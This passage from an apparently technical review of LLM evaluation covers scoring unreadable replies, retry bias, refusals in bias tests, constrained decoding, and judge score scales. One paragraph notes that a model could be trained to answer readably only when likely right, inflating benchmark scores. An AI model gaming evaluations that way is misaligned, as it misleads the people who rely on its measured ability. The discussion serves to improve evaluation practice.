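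Neither figure was a useful estimate. Most of the other replies contained text but no category, and some just repeated a number. When the researchers generated new replies with their standardized pipeline, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%. The bounds for the original run are 0.2% and 100%, and reporting them would have shown that the run measured almost nothing.

Inflation also affected AthenaBench's severity task, where software converts each CVSS vector to a severity from 0 to 10. The score is

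100 × max(0, 1 − MAD/7.7)

where MAD is the mean absolute deviation, the average gap between the model's severities and the reference ones. AthenaBench leaves unreadable vectors out of this average, although its other five tasks keep every question. Berriche and colleagues re-scored the stored replies and gave each unreadable vector the maximum deviation of 10. Nine of the ten models were affected, with a median fall of 55.9 pp. Gemma-4 went from 85.4% to 0.0%.

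Part of that fall comes from the size of the penalty. An average deviation of 7.7 already gives a score of zero, so entering a deviation of 10 for an unreadable vector lowers the average score more than a zero would. Suppose half of a model's vectors are unreadable and the rest are off by 1.1 on average, which alone would score 85.7%. Entering 10 for the unreadable half lowers the score to 27.9%, while scoring that half as zero would lower it to 42.9%.

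On the audit's accuracy tasks, dropping answers that could not be scored, instead of counting them as wrong, changed 19 results by more than 5 percentage points. The median change among those 19 was 41 points, and all of them came from five tasks. The other 31 results on those five tasks changed by 5 points or less, including every result for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Missing answers are rarely a random sample

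Let f be the share of replies that are unreadable, a the accuracy of the readable replies and b the accuracy of the unreadable ones. The score with every reply read would be

(1 − f)a + fb

If a fraction f of replies are unreadable, and a model's accuracy is a on the readable replies and b on the unreadable ones, its true accuracy is (1 − f)a + fb. Dropping the unreadable replies gives a score of a, which is off by f(a − b). Counting them as wrong gives (1 − f)a, which is too low by fb. Dropping them is therefore closer to the true accuracy when unreadable replies are right more than half as often as readable ones.

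*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) reports counts that let us check this. The benchmark tests facts about English and Kiswahili that matter for teaching children to read, such as how many consonant sounds "dh" stands for in the Kiswahili word "fedha". If six regexes find no option letter in a multiple-choice reply, a judge model reads it. If the judge can't resolve the reply, the benchmark excludes it from the denominator instead of counting it as wrong. About 90% of models never needed the judge. The table shows four that did, on the 137 English questions. Its last three columns give each model's score under three policies, calculated from the published counts.

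| Model | Replies recovered | Right among them | Count as wrong (%) | Drop (%) | Use the judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34 | 34 | 69.3 | 92.2 | 94.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6 | 6 | 92.7 | 96.9 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40 | 15 | 38.0 | 53.6 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 1 | 26.3 | 27.3 | 27.0 |

Dropping the unreadable replies would have made Claude look slightly worse than it was and Qwen3-1.7B almost 5 points better. A strong model's unreadable reply is probably a right answer in an unexpected form, whereas a small model's may not address the question. Counting these replies as wrong would have been further off for all four models, by almost 25 points for Claude.

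Counting as wrong works better for very long replies like those in the mathematics tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which were almost always wrong.

CTI-Bench's 2,500 multiple-choice questions allow a rougher check on seven models with many unreadable replies. Dropping those replies gave scores within 2.5 points of the standardized pipeline's for four models, but 21 to 28 points too low for the other three. Counting them as wrong gave scores that were too low for all seven, by 6 to 62 points. It also put Llama-3.3 (24.7%) behind Foundation-Sec (27.8%). Llama-3.3 led by 66.1% to 32.9% on readable answers alone, and by 65.6% to 56.4% under the standardized pipeline. Foundation-Sec's 56.4% is higher than the roughly 43% it would have scored in the original run if every unreadable reply had been correct. Either the extractor had misread some of its readable answers or the model did better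 with the new prompt.

Dropping items also means comparing models on different questions. In the worked example, the 50 questions dropped for A may have been hard. If B got only 10 of them right, it got 710 of the other 950 right, or 74.7%. B would then beat A on the questions where both gave readable answers.

Missing verdicts also cluster. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals came from the one task, out of four, that used COVID-19 passages. Averaging only the remaining verdicts gives such material too little weight.

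### Retrying until a reply parses

Retrying is harmless when the failure is unrelated to the answer, as when a server is overloaded, but it biases the score when right and wrong answers parse at different rates.

Suppose a model gets a question right on 60% of attempts. Its right replies are readable 95% of the time, but its wrong ones only 60% of the time, because it tends to ramble up to the token limit when it is stuck. If the pipeline keeps the first readable reply, the chance that this reply is right is

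(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 70.4%

The retries added 10 points without improving the model. Retries could similarly raise the average score from a judge that explains low scores at greater length, since its low scores would be cut off more often.

On safety tests, retries can replace a refusal with a harmful answer. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent four models the same 90 safety prompts repeatedly. For every model, fewer prompts stayed free of failures under repeated sampling than with only three tries each. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, and a pipeline treats each refusal as unreadable and allows ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the model has a 65% chance of giving at least one harmful answer. The pipeline would record that answer and discard the refusals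 before it.

### What recent evaluations do

Published evaluations from 2026 differ widely in how they count unscorable items. Lelièvre and colleagues recover what they can and exclude the rest. They also record how they obtained each verdict and publish the number of unscored items, so a reader can calculate the bounds on the results.

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026), which gives models six problems to solve within one shared budget, scores missing, malformed or unparsable answers as zero. It also gives zero to a readable answer if the judge or verifier fails or times out, which penalizes the model for a failure that isn't its fault. The audit's standardized pipeline counts unreadable answers as wrong too, but it excludes failed calls to the judge's service from the total, which seems fairer as long as those failures are unrelated to the answers.

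*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as judges of whether an answer is right. It counts verdicts that its parser cannot read as errors, but reports the share of readable verdicts beside each accuracy. With a limit of 10 tokens, that share ranged from 94% to 100%. Dividing a judge's accuracy by its share of readable verdicts gives its accuracy on those verdicts alone. The weakest judge, Llama-3.2-1B, had an accuracy of 43.2% with 94.0% of its verdicts readable, so it was right on only about 46% of the readable ones, and its low score came mainly from wrong verdicts. *SLMJury* left models that always reason first out of the 10-token test instead of giving them zeros.

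Broadwater counts a reply that the judge labels "unknown" as a safety failure. The main data contained no such replies, so this rule had no effect, but a similar choice about incoherent replies did affect the results. GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate was 1.7% if only harmful replies and failures to refuse counted, and 7.8% if incoherent replies counted too. Gemma 3N's rate was 19.5% either way. Counting incoherent replies is reasonable for a measure of reliability, but it makes GPT-OSS-20B look more dangerous than it was.

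Bellibatlu and colleagues report refusals and unreadable verdicts separately, and they report a judge's stability on a task only if at least 100 items are usable. A similar minimum would have prevented CTI-Bench from computing a score of 100% from two answers.

### Refusals that count as unbiased

Tests for social bias often discard a model's refusals before scoring, since a reply such as "I can't assist with that request" contains little to score. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with current or past mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none. When a second set of prompts asked what action to take, for example on a request for housing assistance, Llama refused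 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. Discarding the refusals hides this difference between the groups.

Scoring the refusals made the measured bias smaller. Kashif and colleagues passed them to seven bias measures: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four judge models. A Llama judge flagged replies about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as replies about Americans when refusals were excluded, and 2.03 times as often when they were included. A Mistral judge's ratio fell from 4.96 to 3.78.

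The reason is mostly arithmetic. The three models together gave 180 replies about each nationality. Excluding refusals removes 43 replies about North Koreans and 20 about Americans, leaving 137 and 160. If a measure flags no refusals as biased, including them multiplies the ratio of the North Korean bias rate to the American one by 137/160, or about 0.86. Counting refusals as unbiased therefore makes the models appear to treat the group they refused more often better.

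One word list, HurtLex, did show a larger gap when refusals were included, but only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" was on the list. Without that entry, the increase disappeared.

Even the count of refusals depended on a parsing detail. The original filter matched "can't" only with a straight apostrophe, and it missed 20 of Llama's refusals in the second set because they used a curly one. When the researchers fixed the filter, the refusal ratio between the two nationalities rose from 1.15 to 1.76.

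Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting both the refusal rate for each group and the bias in the replies that do answer. Their evidence of uneven refusals comes from one small model, so little can be inferred about how common the pattern is. But the arithmetic applies to any model that refuses one group more often, provided the measure rarely flags refusals.

### Is a badly formatted answer a wrong answer?

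Counting failures as wrong is reasonable when other software has to use the output. The programming problems in *R³-Bench* require a complete C++ program, which a verifier runs against hidden tests. A program that doesn't compile solves nothing, even if the idea behind it is right. A judge whose verdicts can't be read is also of little use in an automated pipeline. Because the score here is meant to measure usable output, counting these failures as wrong makes no assumption about whether the underlying answers were correct.

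Leaving unreadable items out of the total also rewards a model with a higher score for giving a readable answer only when that answer is likely to be right. Gemma-4 got its 100% by accident, but a developer could train a model for the same effect.

Tests of knowledge have a different purpose. A teacher who asks about Kiswahili spelling can understand the answer "one single sound" as easily as "A". Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight cybersecurity benchmarks is meant to test format, so their standardized pipeline accepts any wording with the right meaning. They note that a benchmark meant to test format would need a different policy.

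When knowledge and instruction following both matter, separate scores are more informative than a single score, which can't show whether a model lacked the knowledge or ignored the format. One argument for counting unreadable replies as wrong is that the prompt usually states the format, and users value models that follow instructions. But on the English questions from Lelièvre and colleagues, this would give Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.3%, below the 73.0% scored by Gemma-4 E2B, which is small enough to run on a phone. Few people choosing a model for its knowledge of English would want that ranking. The evaluator may also have caused the failure, as with the newline that cut off Qwen3.6 before it could answer.

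*R³-Bench* reduces the problem by separating formatting from problem-solving. In the tests without tools, a reasoning model gets a second call, outside its token budget, to write out its answers. With its reasoning mode off and the original problems hidden, the model may only copy answers from its earlier work or mark them as missing. Wang and colleagues checked 300 of these calls by hand and found none in which the model had newly solved a problem. Answers still missing after this step score zero, which is easier to justify because the model has had a fair chance to write them down.

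## Does forcing a fixed output format help, and what does it cost?

Evaluators can prevent many parsing failures by requiring structured output, which follows a fixed machine-readable format such as JSON. However, this requirement sometimes makes the answers worse, and a well-formed reply can still be wrong.

### From a request to a guarantee

Developers have four common ways to get JSON from a model:

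- **A prompt** can ask for it. Nothing stops the model from ignoring the request or adding text around the JSON.
- **JSON mode**, a setting that some providers offer, ensures that a finished reply is valid JSON but not that it has the right fields.
- **A forced tool call** makes the model reply by filling in the arguments of a function, such as one that submits a verdict.
- **Constrained decoding** blocks, at each step, every token that would break a given schema. The schema lists the fields, their types and any permitted values.

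Asking for a format in the prompt often works if the extractor tolerates surrounding text. Biskupski and Kleber tried several formats and found that most models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put a verdict in double brackets or included a valid JSON object somewhere in the reply. Only a few consistently returned JSON and nothing else.

### Masking a verdict token by token

Suppose a judge compares two answers under a schema with two fields in a fixed order. The `explanation` can be any text, and the `verdict` must be `A`, `B` or `tie`. Generation then goes like this:

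1. Only an opening bracket is valid at the start. The judge may have been about to write "Both answers", but the software sets the probability of every invalid token to zero.
2. The software forces the field name `"explanation"` and its punctuation in the same way.
3. Almost any text is valid inside the explanation, so the judge writes freely until it closes the quotation marks.
4. The software forces the field name `"verdict"`.
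5. The judge chooses among `A`, `B` and `tie`.
6. The software forces the closing bracket, and the reply ends.

After blocking the invalid tokens, the software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, write the new probability of a valid token z as

q(z) = p(z) / α

where p(z) is its original probability and α is the total probability the model gave to all valid tokens. Suppose that at step 5 the judge gives `A` a probability of 0.10, `B` 0.06 and `tie` 0.04, with the other 0.80 on words outside the schema. Then α is 0.20, and the new probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The order of the labels stays the same, but a judge that mostly wanted to write something else now picks `A` half the time.

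Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion at each step as log(1/α), where α is the total probability the model assigns to valid tokens. The distortion is zero if every token the model might choose is valid, grows as α shrinks, and adds up over the reply. Forcing a model to write unlikely brackets and field names also puts it in a context it would rarely have produced, which can affect the answer it writes next.

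### Why the explanation should come first

If the verdict field comes first, the judge model writes its label before any reasoning, so the explanation can't change the label. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in JSON mode, every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply put the answer before the reasoning on a task that asks for the last letters of several words, joined together. Biskupski and Kleber's schema for judges avoids this by putting the explanation first.

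Leaving out the reasoning field similarly hurts accuracy. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested GPT-4o on 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH test. It scored 56.3% in free text, 17.0% with a schema that had only an answer field, and 58.7% with one that also had a reasoning field. The order of fields probably matters less for models that reason privately before they reply.

### The 2024 dispute

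Tam and colleagues argued that format restrictions weaken reasoning. They tested five models of the time on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. Stricter formats generally lowered reasoning scores, but JSON mode matched or beat the other formats on several classification tasks. This may be because it narrowed the possible answers.

On GSM8K's grade-school math word problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76.0% when answering in plain text and 49.3% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. Parsing errors can't explain that drop, because they affected only about 0.1% of its JSON replies. Claude 3 Haiku fell further, from 86.5% to 23.4%, but about 60% of its JSON replies had parsing errors, so much of its drop was probably due to formatting rather than worse reasoning.

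*Say What You Mean* is Kurt's reply on behalf of .txt, a company that develops the constrained-decoding library Outlines and has a commercial interest in the question. Kurt mainly objected that the prompts were unequal. One JSON-mode prompt told Llama 3 8B that it must use "the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or list the fields.

Kurt also criticized Tam and colleagues for extracting answers with Claude 3 Haiku, which they had called a "perfect text parser". On one set of stored plain-text replies to the last-letter task, the score was 35% with a strict regex, 57% with Claude and 61% with a broader set of regexes. Kurt wrote the extra patterns after reading replies that the strict regex had missed, so they might do worse on new replies. Still, the choice of parser changed the score by far more than most of the disputed effects of format.

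In Kurt's rerun with Llama 3 8B, enforcing a structure raised scores slightly on all three reasoning tasks: from 77% to 78%, from 73% to 77% and from 41% to 44%. The 4-point gain was on the last-letter task and amounts to only six of 150 questions. Both last-letter scores came from the same JSON prompt, so the comparison shows the effect of enforcing a format that the prompt already specified.

Some of the original findings are compatible with this. A poorly explained format can lower a model's scores sharply, while enforcing a format that the prompt explains clearly may lower them only a little. When Tam and colleagues tested OpenAI's newer schema enforcement on GPT-4o-mini, the model scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in plain text, and did slightly better than plain text on the last-letter task.

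### Hard problems and heavy schemas

Fan's experiments suggest that the cost depends on how demanding the format is. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on the 100 hard MATH problems.

| Format | Accuracy (%) | Typical length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Free text with step-by-step reasoning | 60 | 752 |
| JSON mode | 51 | 436 |
| Detailed schema in the prompt | 34 | 852 |
| Forced tool call | 10 | 328 |

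The 9-point drop in JSON mode was not statistically significant, but the 26-point drop with the detailed schema was. The prompt for that schema was 1,774 characters long and required separate fields, including ones for the known values, the approach, and each step with its verification. In another batch of runs, a simple schema with one reasoning field scored 58.3%, almost the same as free text at 59.0%.

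Forced tool calls did worst because the model wrote only the function's arguments, without showing its reasoning. When Fan made the tool optional, GPT-4o-mini used it on only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%.

Longer instructions explain part of the drop in score with the detailed schema. Averaged over three runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% with a short prompt, 53.7% with a prompt that asked for the same details in ordinary prose, and 34.3% with the JSON prompt. The JSON format itself therefore lowered the score by about 19 points.

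For Claude Haiku 4.5, most of the drop in score came from the token limit. The detailed schema lowered its score from 88.7% to 52.5%, but 49% of the JSON replies reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, the score was 84.0%. Fan reports no parse failures because the extractor took the last number in the reply when it could not read the JSON. In a truncated reply, that number is probably an intermediate result, so the fallback turned parse failures into misextractions.

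Both models recovered most of the loss when they reasoned in free text before writing the JSON. GPT-4o-mini rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to its 59.6% in free text. Haiku rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% in free text.

Fan argues that structured output harms models only near the limit of their ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores support this, at 88.7% with the detailed schema and 89.3% in free text. But in repeats of one detailed-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% originally. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, since scores in the other formats were stable. Even so, evaluators can't assume that a strong model will always handle a detailed schema well.

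### Is the prompt or the mask to blame?

Fan did not test constrained decoding. Two studies that did reached opposite conclusions about it.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared free text with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on mathematics, science and logic problems. For six models with downloadable weights, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Enforcing the format raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points.

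Lee and colleagues found no average loss for three recent proprietary models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, when the prompt only asked for a format. Their schemas were relatively simple, so this doesn't contradict Fan's result for Haiku. Enforcing the format did cause one large drop, of 59 points on mathematics, for GPT-5.4-nano under an XML grammar. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

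Reddy and colleagues blame the masking. The table shows four of the six models they tested on MATH-500. The first two score columns count any correct answer, while the other three also require valid JSON.

| Model | Plain prompt (%) | Schema in prompt (%) | Schema in prompt, valid JSON required (%) | Constrained decoding (%) | Free draft, then constrained decoding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
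| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Describing the schema in the prompt lowered scores by at most 5.2 points across the six models, and adding constrained decoding lowered them by another 9 to 28. But in that comparison, correct answers in unconstrained replies were counted even if the JSON was invalid. When prompt-only replies had to be valid JSON to count, their scores were within 3.4 points of those with constrained decoding for every model. Constrained decoding would therefore have made little difference to a pipeline that accepts only valid JSON, but it would have greatly lowered scores in one that could read answers in any form.

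Scoring may also explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. Lee and colleagues first used rules to compare mathematical answers, but these kept missing correct answers in unfamiliar markup, which exaggerated how much formatting hurt performance. When they switched to a judge, the measured harm shrank. They also tested newer models than Reddy and colleagues did.

Both studies found that separating reasoning from formatting helps. Reddy and colleagues had the model write a free draft, then made a second, constrained call with the draft in view. The draft makes the required tokens more likely, so α is higher and masking distorts the reply less. On GSM8K, the two-step method raised the 1B model's score from 15.2% to 39.0%. Across four models on MATH-500, however, only 73% to 84% of correct drafts led to a correct final reply, so an evaluator who uses a second call should keep the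 draft and check the conversion, as with any other extractor.

### Valid JSON with the wrong values

Requiring an age range in a schema doesn't ensure that the model returns the right one. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model reads a meeting transcript that gives a product's target age as 15 to 35. The model returns "25 to 35" in the correct field, and the reply passes every format check.

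Singh and colleagues tested 21 models on extracting information from encyclopedia text, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text with the schema in the prompt. The share of replies that matched the schema was typically 15 to 25 percentage points higher than the share of correct values. For GPT-5.4, 99.3% of replies matched the schema and 79.8% of values were correct.

Some of that gap comes from matching errors. The benchmark gives no credit for "United States" where the reference has "American", or for the right items in a different order. With partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4 scored 86.9%, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

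Singh and colleagues also had providers enforce the schema on 115 meeting transcripts. The share of valid replies rose by almost 10 points for two Gemini models but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4, a difference of about seven transcripts. They don't explain the fall. The 2,048-token limit is one possible cause, since a truncated reply is invalid even if the schema permitted every token in it. The share of correct values changed little, with differences ranging from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.3.

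*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) shows more clearly which errors enforcement can fix. Five models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each did 14 small tasks, such as reading a receipt. Without enforcement, 11 to 14 of each model's replies matched the schema. With either of two constrained-decoding programs, all 14 of each model's replies matched.

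Enforcing the schema fully corrected prices that two models had written as text, such as `"4.98"` instead of `4.98`. It did not help when Qwen3-0.6B had to search the web and then send an email, because the model called only the search function and the schema accepted a single call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because the scorer checked only that the required arguments were present.

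### What enforcement does for judges

Constrained decoding with a suitable schema prevents verbal grades, ranges, numbers outside the scale and broken JSON in a judge's finished replies. Ayyagari enforced a format in the main runs because the pilot had produced unreadable verdicts. The schema for Gemini judges allowed only `A`, `B` or `tie`, while Claude judges had to submit their verdicts through a tool. A text parser remained as a backup.

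Even with a schema, a long explanation that comes first can reach the token limit and cut off the rest of the reply. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tests, 2% to 9% of constrained replies failed to match the schema, and truncation is a likely reason. Capping the explanation's length can help. Kurt's schema allowed 250 characters of reasoning, which suits a word puzzle but may be too short for judging an essay or a proof.

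The effect of a fixed format on a judge's accuracy probably depends on the task. Choosing between two short answers resembles the classification tasks on which JSON mode did well. Checking a difficult proof is closer to Fan's mathematics problems, so a small schema or a separate formatting call would be safer.

Enforcing a format may also hide a judge's uncertainty. This is an inference from how masking works, since none of these studies tested judges that would otherwise have refused or hedged. Suppose a judge must label an answer `harmful` or `not_harmful`. Without enforcement, it would write "harmful" 40% of the time, "not sure" 54% and "not_harmful" 6%. If "not" is a separate token, 60% of its replies start with "not". The software then blocks "sure", so all of those replies become `not_harmful`. The pipeline therefore records `not_harmful` 60% of the time, even though `harmful` was almost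 seven times as common among the judge's clear verdicts without enforcement.

Enforcing the format brings the parse failure rate to zero, but it hides the 54% of replies that would otherwise have failed to parse and prompted someone to read them. It could also hide a refusal from a judge that would otherwise have declined in words, although a provider's safety filter might still return an empty reply.

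Evaluators can reduce this risk by adding a label such as `cannot_judge`, separate from a tie. If the software provides token probabilities, they can also record α at each step of the verdict, much like the option mass that Guo and colleagues propose for probability scoring. In this example, α is 1 at the first token but only 0.1 after "not", so checking only the first token would miss the problem.

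## How many levels of quality can a judge's scale express?

A judge that rates answers from 0 to 100 can give 101 different scores. If it gives nearly every answer an 85 or a 90, its ratings contain little more information than a pass or a fail, even though every reply parses. Score granularity can mean either the number of levels a scale offers or the number a judge uses in practice.

### Clustering at round numbers

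In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 100. Most of the 64,000 scores fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers, especially 90 and 95. Scores such as 92 were rare, and the judges gave almost no scores from 1 to 60.

A finer scale helped only up to a point. The average rank correlation between GPT-4's ratings and those of human experts was 0.34 on a scale of 1 to 5, 0.43 on 1 to 10 and 0.38 on 1 to 100. GPT-4 is now very old, but recent judges still tend to give round numbers.

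### Counting the levels a judge uses

In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) collected 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts and had three judges score all of them in five formats. Three formats rate one answer at a time: accept or reject, 1 to 5, and 0 to 100. The other two compare each answer with either one fixed answer to the same prompt or every other answer to it.

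Counting the distinct scores overstates a judge's resolution, because a score that appears twice counts as much as one that appears thousands of times. The researchers therefore calculate the effective number of levels:

D = 1 / Σ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of answers that receive score k. The sum is the probability that two answers picked at random have the same score, so D is the number of equally used levels that would produce that many ties. Suppose a judge gives 85 to half the answers, 75 to 30% and 95 to 20%. The sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the judge has about 2.6 effective levels.

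The table shows the range across the three judges for the formats that rate one answer at a time. The last column shows how often the judge's top-scored answer was also the best according to existing GPT-4 ratings. Picking at random would match them 36% of the time.

| Format | Levels offered | Distinct scores used | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for top score (%) | Top answer matches reference (%) |
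|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 2 | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78 | 48–51 |
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66 | 48–58 |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 33–37 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47 | 54–62 |

A related formula that gives more weight to rare scores gives 9 to 12 levels for the 0–100 scale. By either measure, that scale expresses two to three times as many levels as the 1–5 scale, although it offers twenty times as many scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave multiples of five 99.6% of the time, and four scores (85, 75, 65 and 45) made up 70% of its ratings.

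The number of effective levels depended much more on the format than on the judge. This is partly inevitable, since a judge with only two labels must give both items in a random pair the same label at least half the time.

More levels do not always mean better judgments. Comparing every pair of answers produced 14 to 28 effective levels, but for all three judges the top answer matched the reference less often than with the 0–100 scale. This was at least partly because the judges favoured answers in a particular position. The reference ratings came from a model, so none of these figures measures agreement with people.

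Ties matter most when a pipeline has to choose between individual answers, for example to select training data. They matter less for a benchmark average, because 500 pass-or-fail verdicts can still produce 501 different averages.

### Two correlations that treat ties differently

Evaluators often check a judge by comparing its ranking with a reference ranking. Kendall's tau does this one pair of answers at a time. Let A be the number of pairs that the judge puts in the same order as the reference, B the number it puts in the opposite order, and N the total number of pairs. Two common versions are

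τₐ = (A − B) / N

τ_b = (A − B) / √((N − T)(N − R))

where T is the number of pairs the judge ties and R the number the reference ties. In τₐ, a pair that the judge ties adds nothing to the top of the fraction but still counts in the total. In τ_b, it also makes the bottom smaller, which raises the result.

Here are five invented answers, listed from best to worst according to the reference:

| Answer | Pass/fail judge | 0–100 judge |
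|---|---|---|
| V | Pass | 95 |
| W | Pass | 85 |
| X | Fail | 70 |
| Y | Fail | 75 |
| Z | Fail | 70 |

Of the ten pairs, the pass/fail judge orders six correctly and ties the other four, so its τₐ is 6/10 = 0.60 and its τ_b is 6/√(6 × 10) = 0.77. The 0–100 judge orders eight correctly, reverses X and Y, and ties X and Z, so its τₐ is 7/10 = 0.70 and its τ_b is 7/√(9 × 10) = 0.74. The pass/fail judge has the higher τ_b but the lower τₐ. A pipeline that picks the highest-scoring answer and breaks ties at random would always pick V with the 0–100 judge, but only half the time with the pass/fail judge.

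Gondara and colleagues found the same reversal. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, τ_b fell from 0.55 on an accept-or-reject scale to 0.53 on a 1 to 5 scale and 0.52 on a 0 to 100 scale, while τₐ rose from 0.22 to 0.34 and 0.38. They recommend τₐ for checking a judge that will select answers. An evaluator who relied on τ_b could easily choose the format that leaves the most selections to chance.

### Did the format matter after training?

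The researchers then used DeepSeek's scores to select training data for a small model, Qwen3-4B. They trained 66 versions of it, including some on randomly chosen data, and had four other judges compare the versions' answers to 300 new prompts against strong reference answers. Data selected by a judge generally beat random data, but no format beat another consistently enough to rank the formats.

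The test Gondara and colleagues used could not reliably detect differences in win rate smaller than about 3 to 5 percentage points, so they do not conclude that the formats are equally good. The accept-or-reject format did worse than the 1–5 scale in all 12 combinations of judge and amount of data, and worse than the 0–100 scale in 11 of them. The four judges were scoring the same trained models, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem.

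The formats also led to very different selections of data. When each was used to keep a tenth of the data, two selections overlapped by about 2% on average. Many different selections were apparently good enough, so a large difference in how often scores tied led to at most a modest difference in the trained models.

### Agreement with people on three scales

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared judges with people. Twelve graduate students and six judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students rated each item on all three scales, in sessions at least about a week apart.

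The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares the variation between items with the total variation, including differences between raters. Ordinary correlation ignores a constant difference between two raters, but this version of the ICC does not. With n items and two raters, it is

ICC = (Mᵢ − Mₑ) / (Mᵢ + Mₑ + (2/n)(Mᵣ − Mₑ))

where Mᵢ measures the variation between items, Mᵣ the variation between raters and Mₑ the remaining variation. Suppose people give five answers scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives each one a point more. The ordinary correlation is a perfect 1. Mᵢ is 5, Mᵣ is 2.5 and Mₑ is 0, so the ICC is 5/(5 + 0.4 × 2.5), or 0.83.

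In the main comparison, one "rater" was the students' average and the other was the judges' average:

| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral dilemmas) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
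| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended questions) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The 0–100 scale was better on STS-B, and the 0–10 scale was worst overall but best on MT-Bench. The benchmark affected agreement far more than the scale did. Even the worst scale on STS-B gave much higher agreement than the best one on MT-Bench.

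With only 25 items per benchmark, many of these differences could be due to chance. If the ICC behaves roughly like an ordinary correlation, a value of 0.57 from 25 items has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. The differences between scales are more precise than this interval suggests, because the same people and judges rated the same items each time. Even so, the 0–5 scale leads the 0–100 scale by only 0.013 overall.

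The study tested the effect of changing the scale's endpoints. It can't show how many levels are best, because raters could use fractions on every scale. On MT-Bench, for example, judges could score to one decimal place, so the 0–5 scale had 51 levels. The students changed scales along with the judges, so some of the differences in agreement may have come from the students.

This may help explain why Stureborg and colleagues found 1–10 better than 1–5 for GPT-4 on the same kind of summaries. They asked for whole numbers, so the longer scale did add levels. And they measured whether the judge ranked summaries as the experts did, whereas the ICC also falls when a judge is too generous or too harsh.

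Evaluators can't safely convert scores from one scale to another by multiplying. After Li and colleagues put all three scales on a common range, the average ICC between a judge's scores on different scales was 0.96 for moral dilemmas but only 0.74 for MT-Bench. For Mistral 7B, the smallest judge, it was 0.48 on MT-Bench. A 4 out of 5 from one evaluation may therefore not mean the same as an 80 out of 100 from another, even with the same judge.

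### What pass or fail leaves out

Some pipelines collect several grades and then reduce them to pass or fail, which loses the difference between an answer that nearly passed and one that was far from passing. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, works out which changes in a model's answers this reduction hides.

Imagine that the judge has an underlying score for each answer and reports only whether it is above a cutoff of 70. Now suppose training changes the model so that every score moves half as far again from the cutoff:

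new score = 70 + 1.5 × (old score − 70)

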